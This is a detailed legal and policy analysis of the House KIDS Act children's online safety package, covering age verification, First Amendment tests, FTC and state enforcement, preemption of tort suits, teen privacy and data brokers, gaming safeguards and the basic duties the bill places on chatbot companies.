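A site above the threshold would have a year to adopt commercially available technology that determines whether a user is more likely than not a minor. It would then have to block minors from the material. Asking visitors to tick a box saying they are adults would not be enough. The site could choose its own method, and the bill doesn't require government identification. The site would also have to take reasonable measures against circumvention, and neither it nor its contractor could keep or use the data beyond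 what is strictly necessary for the check.

Mary Miller, the Illinois Republican behind the House measure, said in the June 29 debate that more than two dozen states already require age checks on adult sites, according to the Congressional Record. Teenagers in those states can sometimes avoid the check with software that makes their phone appear to be elsewhere. A national rule would make that harder, because the phone would have to appear to be in another country.

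The SCREEN Act is hard to reconcile with the clause against requiring new information about age, because that clause covers the whole act and makes no exception for pornography sites. A site that doesn't currently ask visitors their age could argue that it doesn't have to start. A court would probably reject the argument, since specific requirements normally prevail over general ones and the SCREEN Act would otherwise achieve very little. A short exception for pornography sites could have prevented the dispute.

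The SCREEN Act has the strongest legal precedent of any part of the package. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on commercial sites with a certain amount of sexual material harmful to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains why the Court had earlier ruled differently. In 1997, the Court struck down parts of a federal law against sending or displaying indecent material to minors online. It later ruled against the Child Online Protection Act, a separate law from COPPA, because filtering software seemed to restrict less speech than age verification.

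Those laws banned the material and let publishers use age checks as a defense. The Texas law instead required the checks, and the state had to prove that a site had failed to make them. The Court also concluded that the law covered only material that is obscene for minors, which the First Amendment doesn't protect when the state seeks only to verify age. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and upheld the law partly because Texas relied on established methods of checking age.

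The SCREEN Act also requires the checks directly, and it defines harmful material by the legal test for obscenity as applied to minors. It would probably survive a free speech challenge for the same reasons. But the ruling gives little guidance on age checks for social media, where most of what adults and teenagers read is protected speech.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report within three years on how well the age checks work, their privacy and security, and their effects on speech. Sites would have to start using the checks long before that deadline.

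The Senate's own SCREEN Act did not get out of committee on August 5. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the vote was 15 to 13, but the committee lacked a quorum. Absent senators had presumably voted by proxy, which doesn't count toward a quorum.

### Which constitutional test applies

Courts have often struck down state laws on children's online safety for restricting free speech, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). The KIDS Act is harder to judge as a whole because its provisions affect speech in different ways, and courts would apply different tests to them.

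Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many laws that burden speech regardless of its content. Under that test, the law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. If a law doesn't restrict speech or another fundamental right, courts generally ask only whether it has a conceivable rational basis, and most laws pass.

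The table applies the Congressional Research Service's analysis to provisions of the House bill.

| Type of provision | Example in the KIDS Act | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Age checks on pornography sites | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Access limits | Age checks on social media, if a court finds that the law effectively requires them | Disputed between intermediate and strict scrutiny |
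| Design features | Controls on autoplay, messages and recommendations | Intermediate scrutiny if they apply regardless of content; rational basis if they don't restrict speech |
| Content-based rules | Policies on drug and alcohol use | Strict scrutiny if they require companies to restrict protected speech |
| Content-based rules | Ban on alcohol advertising to minors | A form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech |
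| Compelled disclosures | Usage figures; notices that a chatbot is AI | A lenient test if the information is factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own service |

A court might apply strict scrutiny to all of House KOSA because of the services it covers. Challengers have argued that a law aimed at social media is inherently content-based. A trial court accepted a version of this argument against a Virginia law that exempted services consisting mainly of news, sports, entertainment and other listed material. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in a 2025 ruling on a Florida law, reasoning that the law's definition refers to a form of expression rather than a subject.

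The House definition has no list of exempt subjects, which should help it in court. But it favors services that choose their own content over services built on user posts, and the Virginia court objected to that distinction too.

The Senate's definition may be riskier. The bill as introduced exempts certain news and sports sites, and it covers services that minors are "reasonably likely" to use. The Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to an Ohio law with a similar test of whether children would probably visit a site, because the answer depended partly on the site's content. Blackburn and Blumenthal could reduce this risk by rewriting the definition without changing the duty of care.

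The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear every constitutional challenge to the KIDS Act. None of these appeals court rulings would bind it, but its judges could find them persuasive.

#### Access limits

State laws that restrict minors' access to social media have mostly lost in trial courts, but some have done better on appeal. In Arkansas, a federal judge struck down an age verification law before it took effect, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Florida's law bars children under 14 from opening accounts on platforms with addictive features and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A trial court blocked these restrictions, calling them "an extraordinarily blunt instrument." A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit then lifted the block while the appeal continued, partly because the law doesn't restrict older teenagers or bar children from all social media.

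The Sixth Circuit also let Ohio's parental consent law stand, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law passed strict scrutiny, while the other found that the challengers hadn't shown enough about how it would work to justify striking it down entirely. The second reason comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case that made it harder to strike down a whole internet law by requiring challengers to compare its unconstitutional uses with its legitimate ones. For a package as varied as the KIDS Act, that would take a lot of evidence.

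The Supreme Court refused to block Mississippi's parental consent law in 2025, but that decision offers such laws only limited legal support. The Court gave no reasons, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the refusal, wrote that the challengers would probably win on the First Amendment but hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

House KOSA is milder than all of these laws because it doesn't keep minors off a platform or require a parent's consent for an account. The closest it comes to such restrictions is the default time limit it would probably set for children under 13. Virginia's law limits minors to an hour a day on each service unless a parent changes the limit, and the trial court applied strict scrutiny to it because of its listed exemptions. A House time limit without those exemptions would have a better chance in court.

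#### Design features

Design rules are probably easier to defend. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit partly rejected an early challenge to California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, finding that the law's coverage was content-neutral. The law applies to sites that personalize feeds, whether or not they are social media.

A feature's First Amendment protection depends on whether the company is expressing anything through it. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that Facebook's curated News Feed might be expressive while the transmission of direct messages might not. The House's messaging controls therefore look fairly safe. A company could argue more convincingly that its recommendation system reflects its editorial choices, especially after a Florida trial court held that the First Amendment covers a mixture of human judgment and algorithms. The government could answer that House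 KOSA leaves the company free to design its feed and only lets minors turn it off. Even if a personalized feed had to be off by default, a teenager could turn it on.

#### Content-based rules

Rules about particular topics are the most vulnerable to free speech challenges. Texas required platforms to keep minors away from content that promotes self-harm, substance abuse, bullying and other listed harms. A trial court called the law's filtering requirement "as content based as it gets" and blocked it. The Fifth Circuit upheld that result on different grounds. It held that federal law overrode the state's rule, an argument that wouldn't help anyone challenging a federal statute. An Arkansas court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made platforms liable for certain suicides and suicide attempts after minors saw posts promoting self-harm. It found the state hadn't shown that its existing ban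 on encouraging suicide was inadequate.

These rulings support the House's decision to leave eating disorders and suicide off its list. Most of the remaining harms involve conduct or speech that governments can already punish, such as child sexual abuse material and fraud. The item on drugs and alcohol is the weak point because it covers their "use" as well as their sale. A comedian's video about getting drunk is protected speech. If the FTC required a platform's policy to keep such videos from teenagers, the rule would closely resemble the one in Texas. A court could avoid the problem by reading the item narrowly or by accepting a policy that doesn't restrict lawful videos.

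The Senate's duty of care would face more of this risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that a law that refers only to harms can still trigger strict scrutiny if companies have to restrict speech to prevent those harms. Whether Blackburn's answer that the duty covers design rather than content holds up would therefore depend on what the FTC demanded of companies.

#### Compelled disclosures

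Disclosure rules restrict less speech than bans do, and courts have upheld some that require factual, uncontroversial information about a platform's terms of service. The usage figures in House KOSA's public report are similarly factual. The notice that a chatbot is not a person also seems safe from a free speech challenge.

New York passed a law requiring platforms to have a policy and a reporting system for "hateful conduct." The Second Circuit said the law would violate platforms' rights if it made them refer to that category in their disclosures. The House bill could raise a similar but smaller problem, because the audit has to describe a platform's policies on the four harms. But the platform doesn't have to publish that description, and the bill's categories are less contested than hateful conduct.

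### LGBTQ and reproductive health material

Some civil liberties groups share Senator Markey's worry about how the current FTC would use such a law. Fight for the Future said the Senate committee's bills would let the agency "wipe abortion, sex ed, and LGBTQ resources off the internet," Common Dreams reported.

The House bill bars any government body from enforcing the act "based on a viewpoint" in speech that the First Amendment protects. The clause covers state attorneys general as well as the FTC, and it applies to the whole package.

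The clause covers viewpoint, which is narrower than subject matter. The FTC would plainly violate it by pursuing posts in favor of abortion while ignoring posts against it, but might not violate it by objecting to every post about abortion. The First Amendment would still be an obstacle, since rules based on subject matter are also presumptively unconstitutional. Either violation could be hard to prove if officials were careful about the reasons they put in writing.

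The FTC would also need a provision to enforce, and few items on the House list fit. Abortion pills aren't narcotic drugs, and sex education isn't sexual exploitation under the federal crimes the bill cites. The SCREEN Act's definition excludes material with serious scientific value for minors, which should protect medical diagrams. The most flexible item is probably financial harm from deceptive practices. A hostile FTC could claim that a clinic's posts misled families into paying for gender-related treatment, then ask why the platform's policies had allowed the posts. The FTC would have to show deception, but courts give misleading commercial claims much less protection than political or personal speech.

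The exception for deliberate searches would also help. A boy who searches for an LGBTQ support group by name should still be able to find it, unless the platform has removed it on its own initiative.

Age checks could deter some of the same readers without any action by the FTC. A 40-year-old who hasn't told his family he is gay may leave a forum that asks for his driver's license. The viewpoint clause wouldn't help him, because it limits only what governments enforce, and the forum would have chosen to ask for the license.

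## Enforcement, state laws and lawsuits

Only the FTC and the states could sue companies for breaking the KIDS Act. Families could not. If an app ignored the default settings and strangers messaged a 13-year-old as a result, her father could ask the FTC or his state's attorney general to take the case, but to win damages himself, he would have to rely on state law. How much state law the bill leaves in force therefore matters a great deal to families, and negotiators rewrote that part of the bill twice in June.

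### What the FTC could do

The KIDS Act treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which allows the agency to seek civil penalties for a first offense. For practices that no rule covers, the FTC generally has to get an order against the company first and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks that order. Under the bill, the agency could also ask a court for an injunction, which might force a company to change its product, and for other equitable relief, according to the Congressional Research Service.

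In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, a figure it normally adjusts for inflation every year. The KIDS Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, and the method of counting violations could affect the total far more than the maximum for each one. Suppose a video app leaves autoplay on its least protective setting for 10,000 users it knows to be under 17, and takes 100 days to fix it. If a court counted each account as a violation, the maximum would be about $531 million. The FTC's governing statute also lets a court count each day of a continuing failure as a violation, and if the court counted only the days, the maximum would be about $5.3 million.

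Courts rarely impose the maximum. They have to consider how culpable the company was, whether it had broken the rules before and how much it can pay. To get a fine, the FTC also has to show that the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. This could be difficult where House KOSA is vague. A company that let minors "limit" autoplay to three hours could argue that it didn't know three hours was too long. The FTC might still win an injunction, but would find it harder to get a fine until a court had ruled on a similar case.

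The president would have considerable influence over enforcement. The FTC normally has to offer a civil penalty case to the Justice Department before filing the case itself, and in March 2025 President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners. An administration could leave alone a platform it favored or act first against one it disliked.

The bill's enforcement part provides no extra money or staff. Other parts would give the FTC more work, including a study of minors' social media use, a report on fentanyl sales, a review of companies' safety tools and a national education campaign. The FTC would also have to tell Congress every year how many COPPA cases and investigations it had opened. The bill requires no such report for House KOSA, so Congress might struggle to tell whether the agency was neglecting the new law.

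### What the states could do

State attorneys general and other state agencies could also sue, which would make up for some of the FTC's limits. They would file in federal court on behalf of their residents and could seek an injunction, as well as damages and restitution that could reach families. The bill counts US territories and federally recognized tribes as states, so their governments could sue too.

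A state would have to send the FTC notice and a copy of its complaint before filing, or immediately afterwards if advance notice wasn't feasible, but it would not need the FTC's permission to sue. The FTC could join the case, argue any issue in it and appeal the result. Its involvement might help a small state facing a large company's lawyers, but the FTC could also want a weaker outcome than the state did.

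While a case by the FTC or the Justice Department was pending, no state could sue the same defendant under the act for the same violations. If the FTC sued an app over its autoplay settings, for example, Ohio could not sue over those settings under the act. It could still sue the app for failing to hire an auditor, or sue over autoplay under Ohio law.

The American Association for Justice's *OPPOSE H.R. 7757*, the trial lawyers' critique of the March bill, warned that a federal case would automatically pause a state's case. The passed text appears milder. Under it, a state may not "bring" an action while the federal one is pending, so a state that had already filed could probably continue. States would have a reason to file early, because a federal case pursued slowly or half-heartedly could prevent them from suing for years.

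Constitutional defenses could also cause delay, because the rule that sends constitutional challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., also covers actions taken under the act. If Tennessee sued a company in Nashville and the company argued that the suit violated the First Amendment, the Nashville judge might not have the power to decide that question. The bill doesn't specify what would happen to the rest of the case in the meantime.

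### Three versions of the clause on state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) text for the March markup had a separate preemption clause for each part of the package. Four of these clauses would have displaced all state laws on a subject, even those compatible with the federal rule. The subjects were age checks on pornography sites, minors' private messages, market research on minors and safeguards in video games. The clause on age checks would have replaced the laws of more than two dozen states, including the Texas law that the Supreme Court had upheld, with a single federal rule.

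House KOSA and the chatbot rules already had a narrower clause in March, which displaced only conflicting state laws. But the March text did not expressly allow states to give minors stronger protections, so a company could have argued that a stricter state law counted as a conflict.

The table compares that text with the June 22 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives and the version that passed a week later.

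| Issue | March text | June 22 draft | Text passed on June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in the areas of House KOSA and chatbots | Displaced if they conflict | Displaced if they conflict | Displaced if they conflict |
| State age checks on pornography sites; state rules on video game safeguards | Displaced even without a conflict | Displaced if they conflict | Displaced if they conflict |
| State rules on market research on minors | Displaced even without a conflict | No clause | Displaced if they conflict |
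| Express permission for stricter state laws | No | In most of the main parts | For the whole act |
| Express protection for contract, tort and product liability law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Express protection for general consumer protection law | Yes | No | No |

The protection for tort and product liability law therefore predates late June. The negotiators dropped it from the June 22 draft and restored a version of it before the vote. This history makes it less likely that they wrote it in response to the June 19 news that Meta was seeking immunity from lawsuits, though the news may have helped to bring it back.

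The restored clause, section 704, is stronger than the March one in some respects. It applies to the whole act and takes priority over the rule that the act overrides conflicting state laws. But its list of protected laws is shorter. The March text also protected state consumer protection laws of general application, which ban deceptive business practices by any company, and section 704 doesn't mention them.

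Those laws would probably remain in force anyway, because the bill displaces only conflicting laws, and a ban on deceiving customers rarely conflicts with a duty to offer safety settings. A company might still argue that the omission was deliberate, and that a general ban on deception isn't a law giving "greater protection to minors" because it protects everyone equally.

### Who wanted the changes

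State attorneys general were the most prominent opponents of the March text. On May 26, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to congressional leaders that the bill would "insulate Big Tech" from accountability and that it was too soon to stop states from experimenting. NAAG (2026), their national association, counted 44 signers, including Rob Bonta, a California Democrat, and Kris Kobach, a Kansas Republican. The attorneys general of Kentucky and Florida, the home states of Guthrie and Bilirakis, did not sign.

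The signers also objected to the lack of a duty of care and to the FTC's right to intervene in their cases. The June negotiators left both unchanged but gave way on preemption. In *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’*, Whitford (2026) described the new preemption terms as a substantive Republican concession.

Committee Democrats had made a similar complaint. At the March markup, Schrier said the bill "actually bans any duty of care at the Federal or state level," according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. She voted for the June version, which expressly lets states go further. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had warned in 2025 that children could lose existing protections, called the new clause "appropriately narrow," Crowell & Moring reported.

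The changes did not satisfy critics in the Senate. Cantwell said the House language would have prevented the landmark cases against social media companies in California, and Blumenthal said preemption "should not be a part of it, period," according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Blumenthal's objection is hard to reconcile with his own bill, Senate KOSA, which has similar preemption language, as Casper pointed out. Cantwell spoke on the day House leaders released the final text, so she may have been thinking of the June 22 draft, which didn't mention tort law.

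### What counts as a conflict

According to the Congressional Research Service, courts generally find that a state law conflicts with a federal one when it is impossible for a company to comply with both, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. A state law that prohibited game companies from limiting any user's purchases would probably fail, because the KIDS Act requires them to offer such limits to minors and parents.

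The second test is much less predictable because it depends on a judge's view of Congress's purpose. Section 704 narrows it by preserving state laws that give minors greater protection, but companies and states could still disagree about what counts as greater protection.

#### Stricter parental controls

A court would probably uphold a state law requiring platforms to let the parents of a 15-year-old lock autoplay off. House KOSA lets those parents see the setting but not change it. A company could comply with both laws by giving the parents a lock, and the state could describe the lock as greater protection for the teenager. The company's best argument against the state law would be that House KOSA requires platforms to give minors easy controls for turning safeguards on or off, but it requires these controls only "as appropriate." The Congressional Research Service also suggests that states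 may be able to enforce additional parental controls.

A state law requiring platforms to show parents a teenager's private messages would be harder to judge. House KOSA neither requires nor forbids this. The state would argue that parents could spot a predator sooner. A company could answer that the law wouldn't protect minors more, because it would endanger a gay boy who hadn't come out to his violent father. The bill has no rule for weighing a protection that helps some children and harms others.

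#### A state duty of care

A state law requiring reasonable care in the design of social media would probably survive too. A platform could both take reasonable care and write the policies that House KOSA requires. The state law would address more harms and require more of the company, so it would ordinarily count as providing greater protection.

The company would point to the line in section 213 that rules out reading the House requirement as a duty of care. It could argue that Congress considered such a duty, rejected it and wanted companies to be free of one. That argument would have been fairly strong under the March text. It is weaker under the passed version, which expressly permits stricter state laws, and Pallone told the House that this permission was meant to include duties of care. The state law might still violate the First Amendment, but that question is separate from preemption.

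#### A parent's product liability suit

Suppose parents sue a video app because its infinite scroll kept their daughter awake until 3 a.m. for months and she became seriously ill. They argue that the feature is a defective product. Section 704 explicitly protects this kind of claim, and House KOSA doesn't guarantee companies a right to use infinite scroll, so a court should let the case proceed.

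The federal law could still affect the result. The company would tell the jury that it had supplied every control Congress required, each set to its strictest level, and that the girl had changed the settings herself. Courts often allow compliance with a safety law as evidence that a company behaved reasonably, although it usually isn't conclusive. If the company had instead broken House KOSA by leaving infinite scroll unrestricted, many state courts would let the parents use that breach as evidence, even though the parents couldn't sue under the act itself.

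### The lawsuits behind the clause

These questions became urgent in 2026 because juries had started to find social media companies liable. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, had long been the main obstacle to such cases, so families' lawyers focused on the companies' own design choices. They argue that a feed designed to be hard to stop watching can injure a child regardless of which videos it shows. The KIDS Act expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged, so companies could still use it as a defense, and families could still try to avoid it by suing over design.

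In the California case that ended in $6 million in damages, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, Casper reported. The verdict doesn't settle the other families' claims, because each family still has to prove its own injury.

A New Mexico jury also found against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought the case largely under the state's consumer protection law and later signed the letter against the March bill. The shorter list in section 704 could matter for cases like his, because it includes the tort law that supported the California verdict but not consumer protection law. States' lawsuits also led to Meta's August settlement.

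Blumenthal argued that technology companies were behind the House bill because it would take away these claims and give the companies "a free pass." The final text doesn't fit that description well, because section 704 explicitly protects tort and product liability law.

The cases already in court are also safer than future ones. Most of the KIDS Act would take effect a year after enactment, and courts presume that a new law doesn't change liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. A girl who became ill in 2023 could argue that the law in force then governs her claim. The act is more likely to affect court orders on how a company must design its app in the future.

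### Whether the denial of a duty could help defendants

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers who bring these cases and so has a financial interest in them, made the most serious argument that the lawsuits remain at risk. A negligence claim requires a duty of care. If a court read the federal bill as abolishing that duty for social media platforms, the group argued, a clause protecting state tort law would have nothing left to protect. The group was writing about the March text, but the version that passed still contains the sentence denying a duty of care.

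The Supreme Court has ruled against an injured person despite a similar clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal car safety law preserved liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. But federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Court held that her suit would have undermined that choice. A platform could similarly argue that Congress deliberately chose written policies over a duty of care.

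The comparison with *Geier* has limits. In 2011 the Court allowed a suit against Mazda over a seat belt because preserving the manufacturer's choice had not been an important aim of the regulation. The House clause is also more explicit than the one in *Geier*. It provides that nothing in the act may be read to preempt state tort or product liability law, "notwithstanding" the rule on conflicts. It would be very hard for a judge to read the same act as abolishing the main element of negligence law.

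The wording of the denial supports the same reading. It provides that nothing in "subsection (a)," the requirement to have policies on four harms, may be read to impose a duty of care. This limits the meaning of one federal requirement but doesn't state that platforms owe no duty under any other law.

Pallone's floor statement supports this reading. He told the House that the preemption language was meant to let ongoing suits by attorneys general and families continue, "including those based on a duty of care and consumer protection laws," according to the Congressional Record. Because he was one of the bill's two main negotiators, his statement is better evidence of its intent than most members' would be. But judges start with the text of a law, and some give no weight to floor speeches. Guthrie, the other negotiator, didn't discuss the lawsuits in the debate, so the record has no matching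 statement from the Republican side.

The passed text is therefore unlikely to preempt these cases. The risk was greater under the June 22 draft, which had the same denial of a duty but no clause on tort law. Companies would probably still argue preemption, because even if the argument fails, it can add a year of appeals to a case.

Section 704 also leaves companies another argument. In a negligence case, a state judge often has to decide, partly as a matter of public policy, whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty. A company could urge the judge to follow Congress's example and not recognize a duty. If the judge agreed, the family would lose under state law itself, so a clause against federal preemption wouldn't help. Product liability claims are less exposed to this argument in states where liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how carefully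 the company behaved.

The Senate could remove most of the doubt by adding that nothing in the act limits or discourages a duty of care under state law, and by restoring the March protection for consumer protection statutes. If Pallone described the deal accurately, neither addition should require new concessions from House Republicans.

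## Privacy, data brokers, games and chatbots

COPPA 2.0 would reach far more companies than House KOSA, which regulates social media. Its privacy rules would apply to any commercial website or app that targets children, or whose operator knows or should know that a user is under 18. News sites with reader comments and film streaming services would have to follow these rules, although they fall outside House KOSA. Zweifel-Keegan warned an audience of privacy professionals that the package "probably applies to your company." According to Broadband Breakfast's *House Leaders Reach Deal on Kids Online Safety Package* (2026), the privacy measures also account for much of the bill's growth to 115 pages, about twice the length of the March version.

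### Consent from parents and teenagers

Companies currently need a parent's consent to collect personal information from a child under 13. The House bill would raise that age to 14 and let teenagers from 14 to 17 decide for themselves. The Senate passed its own version on March 5 by unanimous consent, without a roll-call vote, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The table compares both updates, as printed in the Congressional Record, with the 1998 wording reproduced in Zweifel-Keegan and Hales' *Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection Act (“COPPA 2.0”)* (2026).

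| Issue | 1998 law | Senate version, March 2026 | House version, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 14 |
| Teenager's own consent | No rule | Ages 13 to 16 | Ages 14 to 17 |
| Advertising aimed at an individual minor | No separate ban | Ban covers users under 17 | Ban covers users under 18 |
| Limit on what companies collect | Only for games, prizes and similar activities | What suits the service, or what the law requires or specifically authorizes | What suits the service, or what the law authorizes or requires |
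| Limit on how long they keep it | None in the statute | As long as reasonably necessary for the service | As long as reasonably necessary for the service |
| Right to correct data | None | Parents of under-13s, and teenagers | Parents of under-14s, and teenagers |
| State laws | Overrides inconsistent ones | Overrides conflicting ones; states may protect minors more | Same, with express protection for contract, tort and product liability law |

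The House bill would require a parent's consent before a video app collected a 13-year-old's data, while the Senate bill would let the child consent on her own. Only the House bill covers 17-year-olds.

Senator Markey, who was behind the 1998 law, told the Senate in March that House Republicans were marking up a "watered-down" privacy bill. That criticism fits the June text less well, since the new text protects teenagers for a year longer than Markey's own version. Fairplay (2026) had praised the Senate bill partly because it would stop companies from "purposefully overlooking the presence of underage users." The House's "should have known" standard would also make it harder for companies to do this.

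Consent is probably the weakest of these protections for teenagers. Before collecting anything, a company must make a reasonable effort to ensure that the teenager receives direct notice and "freely and unambiguously" agrees. In practice, a 15-year-old who wants to watch a friend's video will tap whichever button closes the notice, as most adults do.

The consent rules also depend on FTC regulations, and the House bill sets no new deadline for writing them. The agency began its last revision of the COPPA rule in 2019 and finished it in 2025. The bans and limits on advertising, collection and retention are in the statute itself, so the FTC and the states could enforce them without waiting for new regulations.

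### Advertising, collection and deletion

The House bill makes it unlawful to collect, use, share or keep a minor's personal information for "individual-specific advertising," even with consent. The ban also covers marketing based on groups of minors who resemble the user in sex, age, household income, race or ethnicity.

Suppose a 16-year-old watches skateboarding videos on an app every evening. The app could show her a skateboard advertisement alongside one of those videos, because the choice would be based on the video rather than on her. It could also show every user under 18 the same advertisement for acne cream. But it could not use what she watched the night before to show her the skateboard advertisement alongside a cooking video.

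Markey told the Senate that the largest platforms had earned nearly $11 billion from US users aged 17 and under in 2022. They would keep some of that revenue because they could still sell permitted kinds of advertising. But advertisers usually pay more to reach people whose interests they know, so each minor's attention would be worth less to the platforms. Pallone argued in the House debate, as printed in the Congressional Record, that protecting minors' data changes the incentive to keep them online. It could remove only part of that incentive, because a teenager who stays longer still sees more untargeted advertisements and earns the platform more money.

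The House bill has a slightly wider exception for advertising that responds to a user's specific request for information. The Senate bill's example of such a request is a "current search query," while the House bill's is "a search query." A company could argue that the House wording lets it show a boy advertisements for running shoes a week after he searched for them. That argument might fail because the advertisement must still respond to his request, but restoring the word "current" would settle the question.

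The limits on data collection resemble the advertising ban but leave companies more room. A company may collect what is "consistent with the context" of a service or of its relationship with the minor. The maker of a flashlight app would struggle to justify copying a 14-year-old's address book, but a video company could argue that it needs her viewing history because its service is recommending videos. The rule would therefore restrain careless apps more than the large platforms that members complained about in the debate.

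The House bill also lets a company collect whatever data federal law, "including a regulation" written under COPPA, authorizes it to collect. Those regulations would contain the consent rules, so a company could claim that a teenager's consent authorizes it to collect more than the service needs. If courts accepted that argument, companies could get around the limit on unnecessary collection by obtaining consent. The argument is harder to make under the Senate's version, which requires that the law "specifically" authorize the collection.

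Parents of children under 14, and teenagers themselves, could ask a company what data it had collected, how and why. They could get a copy, correct mistakes, and delete the data and anything the minor had posted. The 1998 law already lets parents see a child's data and forbid a company to keep it, so the larger change is that a 16-year-old could use these rights without a parent. Her parents would have no equivalent right to her data.

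The right to delete, which Markey calls an "eraser button," doesn't cover copies that other people have posted. If a girl posts an embarrassing video and a classmate reposts it, the company has to delete her post on request but can leave the classmate's up. If the company can run the service without the deleted data, it can't close her account for asking. It may close the account if she refuses to let it collect or keep any more data.

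Schools could sometimes give consent in place of families. The FTC could let an educational app skip individual consent if its contract with the school allows only educational uses of the data. Companies that store a minor's data abroad would have to tell the teenager, or the parent of a child under 14, but would not need permission.

### Data brokers

Many companies that trade in teenagers' data have no direct contact with them. A weather app might sell a boy's location history to a broker, which combines it with records from other apps and sells the result to a retailer. The House bill would require such a broker to register with the FTC every year if it sells or shares the personal data of people it knows are under 18 in exchange for something of value.

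The broker would have to list the categories of data it sells, the breaches it reported to governments in the previous year, and whether it checks the credentials of its buyers. It would also have to provide a phone number and an email address that a human monitors. The FTC would publish all this information in a searchable registry within 18 months of enactment. It could charge each broker at least $22,500 a year, rising with inflation.

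The fee is trivial for a large broker but could matter to a small one with a few thousand minors in its files, which might find it cheaper to delete their records. A broker could also stop recording ages and say it doesn't know whether it is selling minors' data. If it did so to avoid registering, the FTC could call that willful disregard, but would have to prove it.

A parent who searched the registry could find out that a company sells minors' location data, but not whether it had their child's data or who had bought it. This part of the bill would also give parents no way to make a broker delete the data. Pallone described the registry as a first step toward ending the sale of children's data, which is fair, since the registry itself would not restrict sales. COPPA 2.0 would restrict them by stopping apps from passing minors' data to brokers for targeted advertising.

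Another gap is that the bill uses COPPA's definition of personal data, which covers only information "collected online." A broker that compiled a list of high school students entirely from paper surveys might therefore not have to register. The bill would not change brokers' duties to register with states.

### Market research on minors

The package's SPY Kids Act would bar social media platforms from doing market or product research on users they know to be under 17. It would take effect 90 days after enactment, nine months before most of the other rules. Platforms could still do research that the law requires, or that they use "solely" to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety.

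Under the bill, a platform could test whether a break reminder helps 15-year-olds stop at midnight, but not which style of notification brings them back most often. A lot of ordinary product work falls between these two cases, and the bill has a broad exception for measuring how content performs. A company that showed teenagers two versions of a feed and recorded which videos they finished might say it was only measuring the videos.

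The word "solely" could also discourage research that the public would want. Suppose a platform surveys teenage girls about how its beauty filters make them feel, and its designers use the answers both to add a warning and to make the filters more popular. The second use would make the survey unlawful. A cautious legal department might cancel the survey, and then nobody inside the company would have evidence of harm to act on or to leak, as Frances Haugen did.

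### Games

The Safer GAMING Act is stricter than House KOSA about who can loosen limits on communication. House KOSA would let a teenager loosen the limits on who may contact her on social media. Under the Safer GAMING Act, online games would start every player the provider knows to be under 17 at the most restrictive communication settings, and only a parent could relax them.

For most games, the most restrictive setting presumably means no chat at all. A 16-year-old who joined a team shooter could not talk to his teammates until a parent changed the setting, though he could turn on direct messages in a social media app himself. Many groups of players already talk through separate voice apps, where the game's limits would not apply. The rule would most help younger children who use only the in-game chat, where strangers can easily reach them.

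The bill doesn't specify how a provider should check that the person changing the setting is a parent. A 15-year-old with a second email address might be able to approve the change himself. Stricter checks would prevent some of this but would require providers to collect documents or payment details from parents.

Players and parents would also get controls to restrict purchases, limit playing time and keep the minor's profile from being suggested to adults. The bill requires only the limits on communication to start at the most protective level, though *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*, from Rep. Guthrie's office, suggests that these other controls must too. This part of the bill doesn't restrict how games encourage spending or long sessions, such as by selling boxes with random contents.

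The bill is also unclear about which companies have to comply. It defines a provider as a business that runs a digital storefront, console network, or mobile or cloud gaming platform, or something similar. That describes PlayStation's network better than a studio whose game is sold on it. But the studio often controls the chat, so a console company might have to offer a switch for a feature it doesn't run. Roblox, which Pallone named in the debate, offers its games directly and would be easier to classify. It might also count as a social media platform, because its users make most of the games.

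### What chatbot companies would have to do

The chatbot rules, called the SAFE BOTs Act, apply to users whom a company knows, or should have known, to be under 17. They cover general assistants as well as apps that offer artificial friends. There are five:

- The chatbot may not tell the user that it is a licensed professional, unless that is true.
- The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system and not a person, at the start of the user's first conversation and whenever the user asks.
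- If the user raises suicide, the company must provide details of a crisis hotline.
- The company needs reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of uninterrupted conversation.
- It also needs reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and abuse, the promotion of gambling, and the promotion of drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

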